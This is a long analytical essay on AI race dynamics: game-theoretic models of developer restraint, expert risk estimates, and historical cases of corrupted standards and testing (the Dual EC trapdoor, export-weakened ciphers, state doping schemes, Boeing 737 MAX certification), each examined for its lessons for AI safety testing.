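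Luck also changes the result about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, both relax if they are far apart, and both cut safety to win if they are close. In most cases the calming effect is larger, so it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The opposite is true only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at an m of about 6. It is still at least as safe for neither state to know any capability, even its own, though real governments rarely know so little.

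The paper illustrates its model with cases from the Cold War, but these cases don't test it. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that a close rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave his own delayed satellite programme a higher priority. In the missile race, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The cases show states speeding up more clearly than they show states cutting safety.

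An extension of the model may fit AI better because it allows the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster too, as when both sides run risky tests during the race. AI developers that are behind also train and release models, so the original assumption that only the winner can do harm seems too optimistic. In the extended model, each state receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the race becomes more dangerous.

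### Models from 2026 in which developers can slow down

The race models above assume that each team chooses its safety level once. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which firms watch and respond to each other, and can end up showing restraint without government intervention.

In the later of the two, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than a firm at full speed. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a rate β. The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises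 the risk per unit of time that firms face if they race:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium in which each responds only to the current state of the race keeps them both at the pace of safety research.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

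With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A capability gain that raises profits moves both boundaries up, which makes racing more likely. A gain that raises the hazard makes restraint more likely. The repeated game has the same two opposing effects. Faster safety research also favours restraint, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

Even when the risk is high, the leader keeps racing if safety research is already far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for that research to catch up. Firms might therefore have good reason to slow down early but not later, even though the danger has grown.

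Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when a firm can hide a new model until it deploys it. In the middle range of risk, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, much as in the repeated game. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety research, their formula gives the longest delay at which restraint can last. Using the profit and safety values above and their discount rate of 3, that delay is about 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. Above the upper boundary, restraint can last whatever the delay. Outside evaluators who can see a company's internal models would shorten the delay, and they appear to matter most in the middle range of risk.

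The earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that risk comes only from further development. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but if news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. In one worked example, this can happen when news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, although a race would bring disaster after an average of only 1 unit. Fairly slow news is enough to prevent the race in that example because the firms value survival so highly.

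A firm that fears its rival will never stop may be more tempted to keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped if it expects to find out quickly. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore keep the firms from stopping together early on, and only much better monitoring makes stopping attractive again.

Both models' optimistic results depend on firms knowing and agreeing on the size of the risk. In practice, developers disagree about the risk, and no one has measured it. Both models also include only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe on reaching AGI rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though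 they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### How long a lead lasts, and what experts expect

These models all depend on how long a developer can stay ahead. A short lead limits what a defector gains, since its rival soon catches up. But Armstrong and colleagues find that close rivals take the most risks when they know how close they are. These claims can both be true because a short lead makes winning less valuable, while a close race means a small cut in safety does more to improve the chance of winning.

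Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which rivals can make a deal. The laggard gives up a dangerous line of research, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The laggard has to remain capable enough to threaten to race again if the leader stops sharing.

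Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. In a related version of their model, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between the rivals is associated with more risk when enmity is high and less when it is low.

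Some important technological leads have been short. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik, and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb the year after the United States did. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify, may shorten leads further by letting followers build on others' work. If these models stay close to the frontier, they reduce the reward for defecting alone. But they also increase the number of developers that a norm has to restrain, and developers can't withdraw published weights in response to a breach.

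A lead measured from public releases may also be misleading. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so rivals may not know they are behind. The public gap between two companies could then be small while the real one is large, or the reverse. Such mistakes can drive a race even when there is hardly a rival. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

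Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, who gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This was the highest rating, level with dangerous AI capabilities. On average, the panel estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would contribute to a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations added no further safeguards. Catastrophe here includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

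With practical safeguards in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the five risks that the panel rated above 10%. So the experts seem to think that people can reduce the risk from competitive pressure. These figures summarise opinions, and the study did not measure whether competition had caused any developer to weaken a test. They may also be weak evidence of what the people who run the leading companies believe, and those beliefs determine T.

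### Is the rivalry really a prisoner's dilemma?

Some researchers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of AI competition between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma case for racing. It argues that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If this is right, racing is not in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

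The stated preferences of some company leaders support the objection. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

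If they meant it, their companies are in an assurance game, in which R is larger than T. Each developer prefers to comply if it expects the other to comply, but would rather defect than comply alone. Suppose the expected loss from defecting alone is 7, so that T is 2, and R stays at 3, P at 1 and S at 0. In a single round, Norvale does best by complying if it thinks Halden is at least 50% likely to comply.

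An assurance game can still be hard to solve. If Halden could gain a decisive lead while Norvale complied, S might be −6 instead of 0, and Norvale would then need to be at least 87.5% confident that Halden would comply. The possibility of a decisive lead can therefore cause a race even when neither company is tempted to cheat. In an assurance game, it may be enough to show each developer that the others are complying, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to detect and punish breaches.

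The January statements are weak evidence that the companies are in an assurance game. A company gives up nothing by saying it would pause if everyone else did, and one that intended to cheat would have good reason to say the same. A third possibility is that some governments or developers see so little danger that they prefer everyone racing to everyone complying. They face no dilemma, and the threat that others would race too would not deter them.

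The game may also differ between pairs of rivals and change over time. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible because a change in that estimate alone can turn one game into another. Two companies might be in an assurance game over a test for biological weapons, where both fear the result of skipping it, and in a prisoner's dilemma over a slow test for a less serious harm.

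A developer's behaviour is better evidence of its incentives than its statements are. If it secretly skips tests while it believes its rivals are complying, it is behaving as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. If it skips them only after a rival does, the evidence is ambiguous, because retaliation in a prisoner's dilemma looks the same as lost confidence in an assurance game. Similarly, a safety policy clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without comparable ones may be a sincere offer to comply as long as others do, or a prepared excuse for defecting.

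## Hiding a weakness in a technical standard

In the repeated game, a breach becomes more tempting the longer a rival takes to notice it. A flaw hidden in a technical standard can go unnoticed for years, and every product that follows the standard inherits it. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method of generating random numbers for cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The NSA protects American government communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it stood to gain from a standard that looked secure but that only it could break.

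### Why encryption needs random numbers

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key, a long number that an eavesdropper must not be able to guess. Computers also send some random numbers, called nonces, openly and use each only once. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from physical processes, so it uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch a small secret starting value into a long series of numbers.

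The generator keeps a secret internal state, which it updates as it runs. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number, including future keys. The same generator often produces both public nonces and secret keys, so nobody must be able to work out the state from the public numbers. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that someone who holds a particular secret can do this with Dual EC.

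### The algorithm and its trapdoor

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy a certain equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points, and sP means s copies of P added together. A computer can quickly calculate sP even when s is enormous, but finding s from P and sP would take today's computers impossibly long by any publicly known method.

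Write x(sP) for the first coordinate of the point sP. In the smallest version of Dual EC, the state is a 256-bit number. Starting from a secret state s₀, the generator does the following:

- It updates the state to s₁ = x(s₀P).
- It computes r₁ = x(s₁Q), drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
- For more output, it updates the state to s₂ = x(s₁P) and repeats the process.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper sees one output and knows a number d such that P = dQ. There are only 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, so the eavesdropper can try them all. For the right one, the curve's equation gives the point's other coordinate (apart from its sign, which doesn't matter here), and so the whole point R = s₁Q. The eavesdropper still doesn't know s₁, but can multiply R by d:

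dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

Multiplying R by d gives s₁P, whose first coordinate is s₂, the generator's next state. If d were 5 and s₁ were 7, for example, P would be 5Q and R would be 7Q, so 5 × 7Q would equal 7 × 5Q, which is 7P. The eavesdropper needs only a little more output to confirm which guess was right, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

A secret like d is called a trapdoor. Whoever chooses the points can easily create one. P was a standard point on the curve, so a designer could pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and calculate d from e. To find d, anyone else would have to solve the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure. The published points look the same whether or not their designer kept the secret.

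A larger team that included Bernstein and Lange tested whether the trapdoor would work against real software. The team replaced the points in several libraries with points for which it knew d, then attacked the encrypted connections that web browsers use. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took at most about two seconds against one version of BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security. Against Microsoft's library, it took up to about three hours if the attacker saw only one connection. The team also found that Dual EC did not work in a government-certified version of OpenSSL, another library, which suggests that certification involved little checking.

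### How Dual EC became a standard

Several committees worked on the standard at once. X9, which writes standards for the American financial industry, started a standard on random numbers in 1998, and its draft included Dual EC from 2003 onward. NIST later developed its own version with nearly the same text, and NSA staff contributed to both.

In 2003, ISO was well into drafting a separate standard. Its draft did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, based on the X9 draft, that included Dual EC and its two points. Two years later, ISO published a standard containing Dual EC.

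In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked Don Johnson, another participant, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. The trapdoor requires that private key. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in a way that left nobody with a private key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not free to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen why Johnson's reply was significant.

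By 2005 several people involved in the X9 standard knew that a trapdoor was possible. Two of them, who worked for the Canadian company Certicom, described it in a patent application that January. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices with those points to be eligible for government certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but the standard advised against doing so, and a product that used other points could not be certified.

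In 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen found a different problem, a slight bias in Dual EC's output, and two researchers in Eindhoven then improved his attack. Dropping more bits from each output would have fixed the bias and closed the trapdoor. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without this change. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the decision for a 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. He found that the NSA had said the fix was unnecessary and that NIST had accepted this.

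### From the 2007 warning to withdrawal

In August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow explained the possible trapdoor in a short talk at a leading cryptography conference. They did not claim that anyone had d. When the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people never to use Dual EC, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, so it would not withdraw the algorithm.

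RSA Security made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, which other companies built into their products. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used Dual EC, since experts distrusted it and it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA did not deny the payment, but it denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. NIST later said that more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included Dual EC, but this doesn't show how many customers used it.

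In September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* published stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards. Within days, NIST told users to stop using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015. NIST's advice came only after the leak, six years after the public warning about Dual EC, and the revised standard came almost eight years after that warning.

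### Evidence and inference

There is good documentary evidence that the NSA supplied both the algorithm and its points, and that NIST knew a trapdoor was possible before it published the standard. Johnson's email is direct evidence that the NSA blocked a safer way of choosing Q. The programme to weaken commercial encryption is also documented. Its link to Dual EC is less certain, because it depends on classified memos that the *New York Times* described but did not publish.

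The claim that the NSA kept d is an inference, and nobody has publicly shown that the agency used d to read anyone's messages. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. But Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and did not mind if others used different points. His account could explain why the NSA wanted its points in the standard, but not why it blocked a public method of generating Q or why it would have paid RSA to make Dual EC the default.

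A March 2007 revision is harder to interpret. The 2006 version let a device mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. This often broke the trapdoor, because an output no longer led directly to the next state. The revision added another state update at the end of each request, which restored the trapdoor. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected them better without helping an attacker. The choice is suspicious, but it doesn't prove intent.

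### Someone else changes the lock

It is not safe to assume that a trapdoor is harmless if only a friendly government has the key, an argument that defenders of secret access sometimes make. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, learned this in 2015. In December of that year, it announced that someone had put unauthorised code into ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen security devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the internet.

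ScreenOS had included Dual EC since 2008, with a Q that Juniper had chosen in place of NIST's. The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with their own. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis of the software, could not establish whether anyone knew the secret number for Juniper's original Q. But whoever chose the new one could decrypt VPN traffic just by listening to it.

Juniper had said in 2013 that it was protected because ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. But a programming error kept the second generator from running in the default configuration, so the devices sent out raw Dual EC output. The same 2008 release had also lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which helped attackers a great deal because recovering the state takes at least about 26 bytes. To confirm this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and showed that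 they could decrypt a single VPN session without seeing any other traffic.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who broke into Juniper Networks, according to CyberScoop. Juniper (2020) told Congress that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible. A Bloomberg story published in The Star, *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), named APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, and said the group changed the algorithm in 2012. Bloomberg relied on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Former employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper added it to please a large customer despite some engineers' concerns.

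The intruders could install their own secret, so they did not need the NSA's. This required access to Juniper's code, which they could have used to do damage in other ways. But Dual EC let them break the encryption by changing a few constants, a small edit that apparently went unnoticed for about three years. If Bloomberg is right, an algorithm that the NSA promoted to gain an advantage over its rivals helped one of them spy on American customers.

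### Two ciphers with short effective keys

Exploiting a trapdoor like the one in Dual EC requires a secret number. Designers can also weaken a cipher in a way that anyone who finds the flaw can exploit. The usual method is to make the key look longer than it is. A 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and each bit removed from its effective length halves the number an attacker must try.

| Cipher | Used in | Nominal key | Effective strength | Work for an attacker |
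|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Early mobile data | 64 bits | About 40 bits | About 17 million times less |
| TEA1 | Some TETRA radios | 80 bits | 32 bits | About 280 trillion times less |

In 2021 researchers found that a large part of the internal state of GEA-1, a cipher from 1998, could take only about 2⁴⁰ values, and they argued that this was very unlikely to be chance. Lecture slides from UC San Diego quote a design requirement that the cipher be "generally exportable" under the export restrictions of the time. So its designers openly had to limit its strength, but the people who relied on it were not told by how much.

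TETRA is a European radio standard for police, emergency services and operators of infrastructure such as railways and power grids. Its ciphers were secret for decades. In 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, revealed that it had extracted them from a radio. It had found that a step in one of them, TEA1, cut the 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary computer could find in about a minute. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Later that year ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

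The export rules alone may explain both ciphers, so the ciphers are weaker evidence of espionage than Dual EC is. They still left users exposed to any capable attacker. The United States relaxed its controls around 2000, but many websites kept supporting the weak "export-grade" encryption so that older software would still work. When researchers found ways to exploit this in 2015, 10–25% of popular websites were vulnerable. By then anyone could break one of the old 512-bit keys in a few hours for about $75 of cloud computing.

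### What NIST changed

Felten's main criticism was that NIST had deferred to the NSA instead of exercising its own judgment. NIST had no elliptic curve experts on its staff at the time. Felten reported that NIST had asked whether it thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. This seems the most useful lesson of the case, because NIST could have answered the second question without knowing the NSA's intentions.

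Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, also blamed the dependence on the NSA, along with three other causes. The editing committee was insular and played down outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion on the committee, who wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST kept poor records, which made it hard to reconstruct who had decided what.

NIST promised to name any NSA co-authors and contributions, publish all public comments and its responses to them, keep better records and hire more cryptographers. It had previously listed some NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not easily tell that the agency was involved. Kelsey thought these procedures would mostly not be enough to stop another Dual EC. He put more weight on independent expertise, a change of culture and recognising that well-funded attackers might try to weaken standards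 from the inside. NIST could not simply stop working with the NSA, because the law required NIST to consult it and the NSA's advice had sometimes made standards stronger.

### Defences against a hidden flaw

The most direct defence is to choose constants in a way outsiders can verify. A committee might publish a random starting value, called a seed, and run it through a fixed public procedure to produce Q. Anyone could repeat the calculation to check Q, and nobody would know d.

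Generating a standard's constants from a seed by a public procedure protects users only if the designer can't choose the seed freely. NIST's digital signature standard uses elliptic curves generated this way, but the NSA supplied the seeds. If the agency had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a weak one by trying about a million seeds, and anyone who repeated the published calculation would still have got the same curve. Felten said there was no evidence that the NSA knew of such curves, but he recommended that NIST generate new ones through a demonstrably random public process. He also urged it to prefer designs that resist trapdoors whoever picks the constants. For example, Dual EC could have passed its output through a one-way function so that nobody could work back from it to the generator's internal state.

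Open competitions are another defence. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now the most widely used cipher, after researchers from around the world submitted designs and spent several years attacking one another's. In its review, the committee encouraged more such contests. A competition gives many experts a reason to look for flaws and makes it harder for a single agency to control the result, though it doesn't guarantee security.

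Standards bodies can also refuse a design because they don't trust its source. The NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, in 2013 and asked ISO to adopt them. Experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected that the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough, and some pointed to Dual EC. The agency dropped the weakest versions, but ISO's encryption group rejected the rest in 2018. Nobody had publicly demonstrated a trapdoor in either cipher, so the group may have turned down sound designs. A different part of ISO accepted both ciphers for radio-frequency tags later that year.

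Suspicion of the NSA has also affected the standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. NIST standardised one such method, ML-KEM, in 2024 after an open competition. In 2025 Bernstein objected to a plan at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The plan would let secure web connections use ML-KEM alone instead of combining it with an older method. He argued that the NSA was pushing to remove a useful second layer of protection. Supporters replied that ML-KEM had survived years of public scrutiny and that some users wanted a simpler option. Bernstein has a stake in the debate, since he helped design competing methods. The dispute also differs from the Dual EC case because it is about a choice that everyone can see.

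### How far the lesson applies to AI

The institutional weaknesses in these cases could easily recur in AI standard-setting, though the cases are not evidence that anyone has hidden a flaw in an AI safety standard. Few organisations have the expertise and access to judge a test for dangerous abilities, and some of the relevant knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, is secret for good reason. NIST, which now hosts the US government's AI testing centre, could again rely on an intelligence agency or a leading developer for advice it can't check. When a committee receives a threshold or a set of test questions from an interested party, it should ask the better question from the Dual EC review, which is whether outsiders can verify how that party made its choice, even if the committee has no reason to suspect bad faith.

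A broken test may also be withdrawn too slowly, because companies that have built products and compliance departments around it have a reason to defend it even after researchers show that it no longer works. Certification can make this worse, as it did when NIST allowed safer points in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator but would certify only products that used the NSA's.

AI safety tests have no equivalent of the mathematical trapdoor in Dual EC, which gave its owner exclusive access to other people's secrets. A lax test mostly saves developers time and money, and a rival can take advantage of it too, so a government would have less to gain from hiding a flaw in one than the NSA had with Dual EC. Standards for securing AI models against theft or tampering may be an exception, because they rely on ordinary cryptography and a hidden flaw in one could give an intelligence agency access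 to a rival's models.

It would also be harder to show that a weakness in an AI test was deliberate. Shumow and Ferguson could show from the published algorithm exactly how a trapdoor would work. No comparable proof exists for a test of dangerous abilities, and a bad test may simply reflect how little anyone knows about measuring them. A suspect AI test may also be harder to replace. NIST's standard already contained three other random number generators, so users could drop Dual EC with little disruption, but an AI testing body may have nothing better to use.

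## Corrupting the tester or the test

Even a sound standard won't protect people if those it restrains control the test. Dual EC's weakness was in the published text, where experts could eventually find it. In the cases below, the written limits on drugs in sport, aircraft hazards and car exhaust mattered less than who applied them and how. Each problem lasted for years, and routine official testing did not expose any of them.

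### A state that runs the laboratory

East Germany began a secret state doping programme in 1974. Officials gave steroids to thousands of athletes, many of them minors who did not know what they were taking. In 1977 the East German shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive at a competition in Helsinki. Officials then began screening athletes before they travelled abroad, using an internationally accredited laboratory at Kreischa. They kept home any athlete who still tested positive, often citing an invented injury. The laboratory's tests were accurate, but the state kept the results secret and used them to prevent athletes from testing positive abroad. Proof came only after the regime collapsed, when the biologist Werner Franke and the former athlete Brigitte Berendonk recovered the programme's files from a military medical academy.

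Russia's scheme went further, because its laboratory falsified results that other countries relied on. In May 2016, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules and accredits laboratories, appointed McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) traced the scheme back to at least 2011. According to FasterSkier, McLaren told reporters that it was impossible to know how much older the scheme was.

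When a first screening at the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug, staff stopped the analysis and asked the Ministry of Sport what to do. If the ministry chose to save the athlete, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database or entered nothing. McLaren found more than 500 positive screenings that the laboratory had reported as negative. His first report (WADA, July 2016) concluded that the ministry directed the scheme with active help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

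Another laboratory could expose the false entries by testing the urine. Each sample is split between an A bottle, which the laboratory tests first, and a sealed B bottle, which it keeps for confirmation. In September 2012 WADA asked Moscow to send 67 samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow director, knew that ten contained banned drugs. He tampered with the A bottles but couldn't open the B bottles. The FSB then worked on the caps and in February 2013 managed to remove them without obvious damage. Officials rehearsed swapping the urine at a student games in Kazan that July.

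Rodchenkov was also a respected scientist. In 2012 his team published a better way to detect long-lasting traces of steroids, while he secretly developed a cocktail of drugs that tests could detect for only a short time.

At the Sochi Winter Olympics in February 2014, the swap worked as follows:

1. Before the Games, athletes on a protected list supplied several samples of their own clean urine. The Moscow laboratory checked these, and the FSB stored them in freezers in a building next to the Sochi laboratory.
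2. During the Games, a protected athlete gave a sample as usual, photographed the official form and sent the picture to a sports official. The laboratory could then match the athlete to the anonymous bottles.
3. An FSB officer posing as a maintenance engineer fetched the athlete's clean urine and left it to thaw. Rodchenkov's deputy adjusted its density to match the figure on the form. Adding salt raised the density, and adding water lowered it.
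4. At night, after the foreign staff had left, an employee passed the A and B bottles out of the secure area through a hole in the wall.
5. The FSB took away the B bottles and returned them open. The team poured out the dirty urine, refilled both bottles with clean urine and passed them back through the hole.

McLaren had physical evidence to support Rodchenkov's account. A toolmarks expert opened unused bottles as an experiment, which left microscopic scratches inside the caps, and found similar scratches inside the caps of bottles from Sochi. Eight samples had salt levels that are impossible in a healthy person, six too high and two too low. DNA tests usually revealed nothing, since the replacement urine came from the same athlete. But samples from two female ice hockey players, whom officials had added to the protected list late, contained male DNA.

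McLaren linked more than 1,000 Russian athletes to the cover-up and, by his count, passed on the details of 695 Russians and 19 foreigners for their sports federations to pursue. His report is inconsistent in places. For example, it gives the number of Sochi bottles examined as both 44 and 96. It is also better evidence of the scheme than of any one athlete's guilt, which McLaren did not try to assess. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the Sochi penalties of 28 Russians because there was insufficient evidence against them individually.

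WADA's routine checks did not uncover the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, had begun writing to WADA in 2010, but WADA said it had no power to investigate. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner, eventually took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which aired it in December 2014. WADA then planned a surprise visit to the Moscow laboratory, but its inspectors needed visas, so the ministry knew they were coming. FSB officers opened more bottles, and Rodchenkov had 1,417 older samples destroyed.

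The inspectors still took away useful evidence. McLaren later obtained 26 samples that Rodchenkov had listed as dirty, and 25 of the bottles showed signs of tampering. Rodchenkov left for the United States after a WADA commission implicated him in November 2015, and he told his story to the *New York Times* in May 2016.

WADA withdrew the Moscow laboratory's accreditation, expanded its investigations department and opened a channel for whistleblowers. When McLaren's second report appeared, Russia's anti-doping agency and the laboratory were both out of compliance with WADA's code, as Swimming World noted, but WADA had few penalties of its own. A standard that took effect in April 2018 gave it graded penalties, which can include barring a country from major events. WADA's rules now require laboratories to be independent of any organisation that could put undue pressure on them.

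These changes did not end the tampering. Russia handed over the Moscow laboratory's data in January 2019 as a condition of readmission, and investigators found that someone had deleted and altered records. WADA barred Russia from competing under its own flag at major events for four years, and the court reduced the ban to two.

National rivalry has also damaged trust in WADA. In 2024 journalists revealed that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive before the Tokyo Olympics, and that WADA had accepted the Chinese authorities' explanation that the swimmers' food was contaminated. A Swiss prosecutor hired by WADA found no favouritism, but the US government withheld its contribution to WADA's budget.

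Of the cases in this section, the doping laboratories are the closest precedent for AI testing under national rivalry, because a government that wanted its athletes to win also had power over the body that tested them. Ministers who regard an AI developer as a national champion could put similar pressure on a government testing body. But doping mostly harms rivals and the doped athlete's own health, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm the country that built it. A government therefore has a reason to want accurate results, at least in private, and may be more tempted to copy East Germany, which tested accurately and hid the results, than to copy Russia.

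AI testing also lacks an established equivalent of the sealed B bottle used in athletes' drug tests. No Russian tested positive at the 2012 London Olympics, but the International Olympic Committee kept the samples, and by December 2016 new tests had caught 11 Russians. Outside testers do not routinely keep a sealed copy of an AI model, so they may be unable to repeat a test years later.

### A regulator that delegates to the company

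The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lawfully gave up much of its testing role. No manufacturer can sell a new aircraft in the United States until the FAA certifies it, but the agency has too few staff to check every part. The law therefore lets it appoint qualified employees of the manufacturer as authorised representatives. They still work for the company, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the rules. Regulators in other countries also delegate, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best.

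In 2005 the FAA created a programme that let it delegate more tasks to more companies. The agency wanted companies to handle familiar, low-risk designs while its own staff stayed involved in anything new or critical to safety. This depends on someone recognising which parts are new or critical, and Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make its next aircraft look familiar.

Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet, in December 2010. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dated from 1967, because this was faster than designing a new aircraft. It also promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the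 Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that, under this pressure, managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours of work from the testing of the aircraft's electronics.

The larger engines affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. According to minutes from 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing's description of MCAS could therefore affect how much scrutiny the software received.

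The FAA also lacked information that Boeing had. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

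In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know the software had become more powerful. The software also relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

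The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing in two disputes. In one, the engineers thought debris from a failed engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. The other was about lightning protection on the 787. Neither issue caused the crashes, but the disputes are evidence of the FAA's deference to Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

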